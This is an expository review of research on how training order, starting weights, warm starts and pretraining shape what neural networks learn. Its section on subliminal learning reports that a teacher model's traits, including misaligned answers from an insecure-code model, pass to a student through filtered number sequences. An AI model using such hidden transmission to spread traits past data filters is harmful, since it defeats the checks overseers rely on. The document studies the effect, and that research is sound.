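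A small example shows how depth can lead the pathway that learns first to produce nearly all of a network's output. The network receives the same signal through two inputs, x₁ = x₂ = 1, and has to output 1. Each input has its own pathway of two equal weights, so the output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and both products start at 0.001. A defect sets x₁ to zero until the second pathway's product has grown to 0.1. After the defect ends, each product grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so their ratio stays at 1 to 100, and training ends with products of about 0.01 and 0.99.

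If each pathway had a single weight instead, both weights would grow at the same speed after the defect, and the same head start would leave them at 0.45 and 0.55. Both networks give the right answer when both inputs are present, but with only the first input, the deeper network outputs 0.01 and the shallower one 0.45. More training on the original example can't change this, because the error is already zero.

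This result depends on the two inputs being exact duplicates. If each carried its own noise, the best solution would use both, and even the deeper network would slowly move towards it. Blurred pictures might have a similar effect by giving coarse shapes a head start over fine detail, but image classifiers are much more complicated than this example.

### No critical period by default in language models

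People who learn a language late usually master it less well than people who learn it in childhood. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that language models don't show this effect under normal training. It appeared only when the researchers artificially made the models less able to change late in training. This is evidence against the effect being an unavoidable result of learning, as the growing rigidity Elman described might suggest.

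One possible reason is that the earlier networks that became entrenched in what they had learned first were extremely small, while the language models may have had capacity to spare. The kind of change may also matter. A new language replaces familiar words and rules but leaves the input intact, so it may be more like the swapped labels that Achille and colleagues' networks coped with than like blur. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The result concerns particular language models under one style of training, so it rules out a universal critical period but not all lasting effects of order.

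### Opposite orders followed by the same training

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers that started with identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9 for ten epochs, while the other learned the two groups in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits. Mutlu reset the optimiser's momentum before this shared phase, so the earlier order could affect later training only through the weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many studies don't report whether they do this, which makes effects of order hard to attribute.

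For each pair, Mutlu calculated CKA at two layers, averaged the two values and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 0 means the representations match perfectly. After 10,000 shared updates, the average score over 20 pairs was 0.153. Five pairs continued to 50,000 updates, about 128 passes through the shared data. By then, the networks in each pair differed in accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points and made different predictions on 2.9% of the test images, and the score was 0.190.

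That disagreement is large for networks this accurate. The two groups got 1.52% and 1.68% of the images wrong, so two networks with no errors in common would disagree on only about 3.2%. On average, both networks in a pair were wrong on less than 0.3% of the images, so most of their mistakes were different.

Further experiments changed the tasks and the activation function:

| What the networks learned in opposite orders | Activation function | Learning rate | Shared updates | Score | Prediction disagreement |
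|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | ReLU | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | ReLU | 0.05 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits | ReLU | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.165 | 2.4% |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | ReLU | 0.04 | 50,000 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | LeakyReLU | 0.04 | 50,000 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. LeakyReLU multiplies them by 0.01 instead, so a neuron never becomes completely unresponsive. With LeakyReLU, the neuron that learned A first in the example at the start of this section would become active on B again after 56 more rounds of training and then learn B. Mutlu's lower score with LeakyReLU is consistent with silent neurons preserving some of the difference. However, changing only the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.04 lowered the ReLU score by almost as much. With five pairs in each condition, these comparisons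 are suggestive at best.

The main weakness is that Mutlu didn't measure the score for two networks that learned the digits in the same order and differed only by a tiny perturbation. A minimal change to one starting weight separated Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, and reversing the tasks is a much larger disturbance. If a tiny perturbation also produced a score of 0.19, the order of the tasks would have separated the networks without leaving a mark specific to that order.

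Mutlu did find a hint of such a mark in another test. After 10,000 shared updates, he froze the networks and trained a new final layer on their internal activations. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks trained first on digits 0 to 4 did better by an average of 0.58 percentage points. Random divergence should not consistently favour one order. But the advantage was small, and it shrank to 0.09 points with 500 examples per digit. The statistical evidence was clear at only one of the four amounts of data he tried.

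The experiments also didn't use weight decay, although weight decay was the fastest way to erase the influence of the starting scale in Das and colleagues' classifiers. They tested only one small network design on handwritten digits, and were reported in a single-author preprint from September 2026. The score shows that shared training doesn't necessarily bring two separated networks back together, but it doesn't show how much of their difference is due to order.

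### Traces of when a model learned a fact

A language model can retain a more specific trace of the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, randomly divided into six groups that the model learned one after another. They replaced each name with a made-up one so the model couldn't use what it already knew about the person. After training, they asked about these people using a type of question the model hadn't trained on and recorded its activations.

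When they averaged the activations for each group, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to distinguish people in the first group from those in the last. It was over 90% accurate on people it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50%. Groups learned close together were harder to tell apart. The probe did no better than chance when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start. This control isolates the effect of order, which Mutlu's experiments don't do.

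Forgetting doesn't fully explain the trace. The researchers also ruled out simple differences in loss, confidence and activation size as explanations. Training again on an old group moved it toward the "most recent" end of the line, and training on a group for 15 epochs instead of five moved it further toward that end. So a group's position reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on it.

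Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs. In a version with more natural made-up names and more varied sentences, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. Since every group was now equally recent, recency can't fully explain the probe's accuracy. The researchers suggest that gradient descent doesn't remove a difference unless it interferes with the task, much as it leaves some directions of the starting weights unchanged in linear regression.

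A trace in the activations doesn't necessarily affect what a model writes, but the model could learn to use it. After extra fine-tuning on questions about when it had learned particular names, it gave the correct training stage for about 80% of the names that weren't in those questions.

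## How does a start state change what the same data teach?

Mutlu trained pairs of networks that started from the same weights but differed in the order of their experience. The opposite comparison keeps the experience the same and changes the starting weights. Random starting weights differ only by chance, but starting weights can also come from earlier training, which can help or hinder a network when it trains on new data.

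People have long asked how much children must already know in order to learn. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky began to argue that children hear too little of a language to learn it without rich innate knowledge. When networks trained by backpropagation acquired some language skills in the 1980s, many people took this as evidence against him. Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, replied that the evidence was much weaker than it seemed.

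One of their examples is the sentence "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max." English speakers know that "the one" can mean either "the story" or "the funny story". A very different but comparably simple grammar would allow only the first reading, and it would fit almost everything a child hears. The same problem arises for networks. Indefinitely many networks give the same results on any finite sample of sentences but different results on other sentences, so a training procedure that reliably produces the right network must strongly favour some networks over others. If a network did learn language as a child does, that would show that its training procedure is biased, and in the right way.

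Ramsey and Stich call this conclusion minimal nativism and consider the argument for it "entirely conclusive". They leave open the stronger claims that the bias goes beyond the principles a good scientist would use to choose between theories, such as simplicity, and that it is specific to language.

The bias in their argument could come from the starting weights, the network's architecture, or the learning algorithm. To find out what starting weights can contribute, researchers have to change them and keep everything else the same.

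### Starting weights learned from artificial languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with a recurrent network. They began with a Bayesian learner that Yang and Piantadosi had built to infer the rule behind an artificial language from a few strings. Given AB, ABAB and ABABAB, for example, the rule might be "one or more copies of AB". The learner's prior favours rules with short descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer this preference to the network's starting weights by repeating four steps:

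1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw training and test strings from the language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original weights so that a new copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

After 25,000 rounds, the network was trained on 56 languages it had not seen before. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner. The same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many.

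McCoy and Griffiths then trained networks from the learned start and from a random start on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. On the full data set, the learned start reduced perplexity only slightly, from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when a small network was trained on one thirty-second of the text, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. Large networks trained on very little text gained less. They suggest that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt weights tuned to languages with at most ten symbols, and that larger networks have more weights to adapt.

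Researchers disagree about whether these starting weights contain a prior. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses that influences the result throughout learning, while the starting weights are a single point. This distinction matters less in linear regression, because gradient descent ends at the posterior mean for a normal prior centred on the starting weights, but no such result covers the recurrent network.

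McCoy and Griffiths had also stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network fitted the training strings better but did worse on a larger test set. A Bayesian learner would normally have kept the simpler rule.

The original test may also have been too easy, since it used only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which were in the training data. One language consists of n copies of A followed by n copies of B. After training on 1,000 strings with n up to 16, the network scored perfectly on the original test. But the longest string whose end it predicted correctly had n = 38, while the Bayesian learner's rule works for any n. A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes that the results show rapid learning of English.

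Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose that the learned starting weights contain useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple rules. They repeated the procedure with languages chosen to favour complex rules, and the resulting weights worked just as well. Training on a single language could be as useful as training on 5,000 if that language required a mechanism that later languages also needed. If the starting weights encoded a prior matching the languages used to create them, weights created from one language should have been a very poor start for any other. The benefit disappeared in a type of recurrent network that has trouble learning to count.

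McCoy and Griffiths' main comparison still holds. The same few examples led to better results from one start than from another, even if the better start contained something closer to a set of tools than a prior.

### Brackets and proofs before English

A simpler way to prepare starting weights is pre-pretraining, which means training a language model on artificial sequences before any ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used languages made of matching brackets, which have nested structure but no meaning. A model with a billion weights then needed 33% fewer tokens of English to reach the same loss than it would have otherwise. But they trained it on only about 1.6 billion tokens of English, so the advantage might have disappeared with more.

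In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested this by training four copies of a model with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of English. One copy started from random weights, and the other three first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data. The study's new kind of artificial data was formal proofs, in which the model had to produce the next step. For example, the premises "if P then Q" and "P" allow the step "Q". After this first stage, they replaced the weights tied to the artificial vocabulary with random ones and kept the rest.

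| Training before English | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logical proofs | 11.07 | 87.4% |

The model that started with proofs reached 80% accuracy on the language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the one with a random start. But its perplexity was only 1% lower, and on a standard test of grammar all four models levelled off at about the same score. The models differed on tasks that tested narrower skills, such as changing the form of a word.

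The size of the gain on those tasks is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues trained each model on the full data only once. They also kept a task only if at least one of the three models with artificial training reached 80% on it, which would have excluded any task that only the model with the random start had mastered. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* gives better evidence that such effects are not just chance, because the effects it reports were consistent across seeds.

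The models' internal organisation also differed after 100 billion tokens. As measured by CKA, the middle layers of the model that began with proofs were less similar to the random-start model's than those of the other two models were. Ordinary differences between seeds could explain part of this gap. When the researchers deleted 40% of the weights, the model that began with proofs lost 14.4% of its original accuracy score, compared with 24.7% for the random-start model.

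### A preference learned from numbers

In these experiments, a good start state helped a network learn something plainly in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that the start state can also determine whether apparently irrelevant data have any effect.

Researchers instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student had never received the instruction about owls, but when they asked for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

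More serious traits could spread the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had been fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

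The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which affected each other and, according to Cloud and colleagues, started from the same initial weights. This suggests that the numbers did not simply contain a coded message about owls, since other capable models should have been able to learn from one too.

A much smaller experiment made the role of the starting weights clearer. Cloud and colleagues gave a network for handwritten digits three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained this network, the teacher, to recognise digits using only its ten ordinary outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit or a label, but it classified more than half of the test digits correctly,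 where guessing would give 10%. A student with different random starting weights learned nothing useful about digits.

### Why one small step is enough

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that have the same architecture and the same starting weights θ₀. The teacher takes one sufficiently small gradient step on any smooth loss. The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, using either squared error or cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. To first order, the student's step can't increase the loss that the teacher trained on.

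The squared-error case takes only a few lines. Let the teacher's new weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction that lowers its loss fastest. Let J be the table of slopes of each output with respect to each weight, for an input x. The teacher's outputs on x have then changed by about εJΔ, and the student's gradient step towards them, with learning rate η, is

ηεJᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, take the dot product with Δ:

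Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. The student moves along that direction whenever the teacher's step changed the outputs on x, even if x is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

A student with a different start has different slopes, so the square no longer appears. In a tiny network, for example, a hidden neuron with weight a receives an input that is always 1. The main output is ab and the extra output is ac. The teacher takes one step towards a main output of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. Two students then train only on the extra output until theirs matches the teacher's.

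| Network | Start (a, b, c) | Main output before | Main output after | Extra output before | Extra output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.5 | 0.5125 |
| Student, same start | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5025 | 0.5 | 0.5125 |
| Student, other start | (−1, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5025 | 0.5 | 0.5125 |

Both students' extra outputs start at the same value and reach the same new value. The first student's main output rises, as the teacher's did, because both outputs depend on *a*. The second student's main output falls because its weights connect the two outputs in the opposite way. Over many random starts, the rises and falls would tend to cancel.

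The first student picks up only about 4% of the teacher's change. The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, and a large effect has to build up over many inputs and many steps. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights and the student trained on sampled, filtered text.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a teacher that is given an instruction. According to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the instruction has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and fine-tuning changes the student's weights so that they add a similar vector. If so, the instruction acts much like a small change to the teacher itself, and the student imitates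 that change.

### How much of the start do teacher and student need to share?

Other groups have reproduced the effect with open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B among the models that have shown it, and attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect also occurs when all the weights are trained, and with plain SGD. Their findings count against both the LoRA explanation and a suggestion by Blank and colleagues that adaptive optimisers are necessary.

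Tang and colleagues then tested how much the teacher and the student need to have in common, using versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it generate numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that ended up assigning the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical gain among those students.

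| What the two pretrained models shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All their weights | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer was by far strongest between copies of the same pretrained model, but some occurred in every case, even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which the student can't move the wrong way, but it doesn't rule out transfer when that condition fails.

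The condition also concerns the teacher's weights at the start of its new training. Two Pythia models that began pretraining with the same random weights but received the data in different orders have different weights by the end, so the theorem doesn't cover the second row either. In the OLMo models, the median gain was 2.1 points for models that shared random starting weights and 3.4 points for models that had trained on the same text, so sharing starting weights gave no advantage over sharing text.

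Tang and colleagues had to retrain some models for this comparison because they found that the released ones had not used different initialisation seeds. Those models belong to a PolyPythias set in which only the starting weights were meant to vary. The runs that vary both the weights and the data order are a separate set.

Part of the signal may be simple enough for different models to share. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so how much the frequencies matter seems to depend on the model.

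Starting from the same model as the teacher gave students no consistent advantage when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token instead of on sampled numbers. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. In a version of this experiment that used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, so much of this signal was about animals.

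The student's stage of training also mattered. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, a teacher made from a Pythia model at step 2,000 of pretraining could pass on its preference to students from much later steps. Teachers from later steps had stronger preferences, but almost none of these passed to a student from step 2,000. A network apparently has to develop some structure before this kind of data can affect it.

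Researchers also disagree about what the student acquires. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can raise the probability of a related trait in the student, sometimes by more than it raises that of the original trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student trained by an owl-loving teacher may have acquired only the concept of owls, which would be enough to make it name owls more often. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text. In practice the starting weights still matter a great deal, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

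### When a trained start lowers accuracy

Earlier learning can also make a network worse at learning from new data. A company that collects new examples every week could continue training last week's network, which is called a warm start, or train a new one from random weights on all the data so far. The warm start usually takes less time, but *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2020) found that it can produce a less accurate network.

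"On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training" describes a ResNet-18 trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images until it fit them, then on the full set. With the Adam optimiser, it classified about 74% of the test images correctly, while a network trained on the full set from random weights reached about 78%. Both fit the training images almost perfectly. The data in the final phase were the same, so the difference came from the starting weights. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost much less accuracy. Its loss has no separate basins, so training tends towards the same solution from any start.

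Ash and Adams found that old and new examples produced gradients of very different sizes. In a classifier with two possible answers, the gradient on an example is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. If the network scores the right answer 5 higher than the wrong one on an old example, that probability is 0.7%. If it scores the wrong answer 5 higher on a new example, the probability is 99.3% and the gradient is about 148 times as large, so the new examples dominate training.

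Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights divides every output by four. The predictions stay the same, but the margin falls from 5 to 1.25, and the ratio between the two gradients falls from 148 to 3.5. In their experiments, shrink and perturb recovered most or all of the lost accuracy and kept much of the time saved by a warm start.

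Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024) argue for a different explanation in *DASH*, which is that a network trained on a small data set memorises details of individual examples. When more data arrive, the network already fits the old examples, so their gradients are too small to replace the memorised details with more general features. This resembles the lasting harm from blurred images in Achille and colleagues' experiments. The two explanations are compatible, because shrinking the weights restores the gradients on old examples. But if memorised details are the main problem, shrinking some directions in the weights more than others, as DASH does, should help.

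### Ossification

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much a pretrained start is worth in data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. They then calculated how much additional code a model with random starting weights would need to match a pretrained one. For models with little code to train on, the answer followed a simple formula:

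D_T ≈ k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38.

Here D_T is the amount of additional code that pretraining replaces, D_F is the amount of code in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. With ten times as many weights, pretraining replaces about 2.4 times as much code. With ten times as much code in fine-tuning, D_T grows by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining replaces a shrinking share of the total. Similarly, new examples reduce the influence of the starting weights in linear regression.

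The formula predicts that the benefit of pretraining becomes relatively small but never negative. Yet small models trained on plenty of code did worse when they started from pretrained weights than from random ones. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the pretrained weights seemed unable to adapt fully to the new data. The term doesn't explain why this happens. The problem appeared mainly in small models, possibly because larger ones have more capacity to spare.

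### Loss of plasticity

Continual learning extends the warm start from one change of data to a long series, with each task starting from the weights left by the previous one. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish one pair of ImageNet classes, then another, for thousands of tasks. In a 2023 version of the work, they reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

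This isn't catastrophic forgetting, because each test covered only the task the network had just learned. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, but the network started them from a different state.

Alongside the decline, the weights grew larger, more neurons became inactive on almost every input, and the activations varied in fewer directions. Like the silent neuron in the first section, an inactive neuron can't learn anything from a new task.

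Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few neurons throughout training. It estimates each neuron's usefulness from the size of its activations and outgoing weights. It gives the least useful neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the new neurons don't immediately disturb the output. At a replacement rate of 0.0001 per step, a layer with 100 neurons would have one replaced every 100 steps. Continual backpropagation kept accuracy high over thousands of tasks. Weight decay and shrink and perturb also helped, while some common methods, including Adam and dropout, could make the decline worse.

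Later work disputes that any one of these changes explains the loss of plasticity. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues showed that networks can lose plasticity without having many inactive neurons, and that the size of the weights and the diversity of the activations don't reliably predict plasticity loss in every setting. They linked it to changes in the curvature of the loss function. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle and colleagues concluded that several mechanisms operate independently, so fixing one may leave the others in place. Combining layer normalisation with weight decay worked well against plasticity loss in many of their tests.

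*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) offers another remedy, a penalty that pulls weights towards their random starting values. Weights that the current task doesn't need then drift back to those values, from which they can learn again. In the classifiers that Das and colleagues trained, the training that erased the influence of the starting scale often produced good results, but preserving some influence of the starting weights can be better when the tasks keep changing.

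### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Language models go through at least one such change when they are fine-tuned after pretraining. More pretraining normally improves the base model, but it can also make the model a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B to follow instructions, starting from versions saved after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The 3-trillion-token version ended up more than 2% worse on several standard tests.

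They explain this by saying that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, it did more damage to the ones that had been pretrained longer. Suppose longer pretraining lowers a model's loss from 3.00 to 2.95, but increases the loss added by a given change in the weights from 0.02 to 0.10. The longer-trained model is ahead by 0.05 before the change and behind after it, at 3.05 compared with 3.02. A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning limits the damage, but it can also limit how much the model learns from the new data.

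A more sensitive start isn't always worse, as one of Kwok and colleagues' BERT tasks showed. The new task may gain more from the longer pretraining than it loses from the greater sensitivity.

The amount of text may not be the only cause of the growing sensitivity. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined the damage from rounding a model's weights, which is another small change to them. The damage grew mainly once the learning rate began to fall, largely regardless of how much text the model had seen. When the learning rate falls steadily throughout a run, later versions of the model have trained both on more text and at lower learning rates, so comparing saved versions from that run can't separate the two effects. If the learning rate schedule is largely responsible, developers could keep a model easier to fine-tune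 by changing how pretraining ends, without cutting any text.

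## Can a model's behaviour be predicted without knowing its training path?

A developer chooses a model's data, design and training settings before training begins, but not the route that training takes through weight space. Some researchers think the route hardly matters, because most sets of weights that fit the data compute similar, simple functions. Others think the features a network learns early change what it learns next, so nobody can predict its behaviour without following the route.

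### From weights to functions

Each setting of the weights computes one function, but many settings can compute the same one, as the swapped neurons in the first section showed. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues study this mapping from weights to functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). The mapping can be very uneven, with some functions computed by far more settings than others.

A single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and "no" otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, the neuron has 27 possible settings. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four input combinations, and the neuron can compute 13 of them. Twelve settings always output "no" and four always output "yes", while each of the other 11 functions has only one setting.

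Suppose the training data are the inputs (0,0) and (1,0), and the right answer to both is "no". Four functions fit, one for each way of answering the remaining two inputs. But 12 of the 15 settings that fit always answer "no", so someone who picks a fitting setting at random gets that function 80% of the time. In general, for any function f that fits the training set S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the share of all weight settings that compute f, and P(S) is the share that fit the data.

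Researchers call this preference simplicity bias. It comes from the network's design and the range of its weights, so it exists before training. It helps only when the right answer is simple. If the task here were logical "and", choosing at random among the weight settings that fit the data would find it once in 15 tries on average. For large networks, Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that a function's share of the weight settings shrinks exponentially as its description gets longer.

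### A million trained networks

If training picked at random among the weight settings that fit the data, the mapping from weights to functions would determine the odds of each outcome, and the details of gradient descent would not matter. Mingard and colleagues tested how close SGD comes to this. They trained a million copies of a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones. Each copy started from new random weights and trained on the same 10,000 images until the first epoch in which it made no training errors. They then recorded each copy's answers to 100 test images and treated each list of answers as one function.

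Networks with random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the comparison used a million samples from a Gaussian process instead, which describes how random networks behave in the limit of infinite width.

Of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists of answers, a few tens made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 lists found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Their frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The frequencies were also correlated in tests with other optimisers, with pictures of clothing and, more loosely, with film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the mapping is the main source of the bias towards good solutions and that the optimiser makes smaller corrections.

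This agreement is impressive given how many lists were possible, but it concerns the odds over many runs. A single run can remain unpredictable even when the odds are known exactly. In noiseless linear regression, for example, gradient descent samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, yet two runs can still keep most of their initial disagreement. Even if SGD is a Bayesian sampler, the seed would be unimportant only if the posterior were narrow.

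The test images also came from the same source as the training images. Two networks count as the same function if they agree on those 100 images, even if they differ on others. The copies of BERT that learned different rules for swapped sentences could have looked nearly identical in such a test.

### Training by guessing

A more direct approach trains networks without gradients. In guess-and-check training, a researcher repeatedly draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried this and other gradient-free methods in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*. They found test accuracy comparable to SGD's with few training examples, the setting where these methods are computationally feasible.

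In a toy example, they showed that poor solutions existed by giving SGD a "poisoned" loss that rewarded failure on five test examples. SGD found networks that fit all 11 training examples but failed on those five. Ordinary training didn't reach such networks, which they attribute to the loss landscape. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that the network's architecture is responsible instead. Its researchers could reproduce the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they had built to lack simplicity bias.

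Guessing soon takes too much computation as the data set grows. If each guess had an independent 50% chance of being right on each of 32 yes-or-no examples, a perfect fit would take about 4 billion guesses on average. For 600 images in ten classes, it would take 10⁶⁰⁰. Simplicity bias improves those odds, but not enough to make guessing practical for ordinary data sets.

Researchers have also disputed the small experiments. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guessed networks did worse than SGD-trained networks on up to 32 examples, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the initial weights and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics and far more data, and found that typical low-loss networks often performed as well as SGD-trained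 ones or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested sizes in between. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all of which could only be −1 or 1. Instead of guessing, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Flip a few weights at random.
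2. Calculate the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change readily if the estimated count for the new combination is low, and rarely if it is high.
4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands.

As the walk is pushed away from common combinations, it visits rare ones too, and the estimates settle. The most common test accuracy among perfect fits is then what random guessing would almost certainly reach. The longest run took 645 hours. For the smallest network on handwritten digits, the results were:

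| Training images | Random fit | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's lead fell from 27.4 to 6.7 percentage points with more data in one case, and that the lead of gradient training also shrank in most of their other cases. They conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as data accumulate.

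However, the table doesn't settle whether random fits catch up, even at this scale. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step, beat SGD here. Random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On clothing pictures, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also say they don't aim to model large-scale training.

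### What theory adds to the case

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data can generalise when a small network explains the data. A large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways. For example, if a surplus neuron has almost no influence on the output, its incoming weights can take nearly any value. The weight settings that reproduce the small network therefore outnumber those that fit the training data by accident and fail on other data.

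Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error after n examples is then at most about

w · d · W · D / n.

For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. A weaker form of the guarantee holds when some labels are wrong. However, Madhow and Wang assume that the small network exists and measure error only on inputs from the training distribution.

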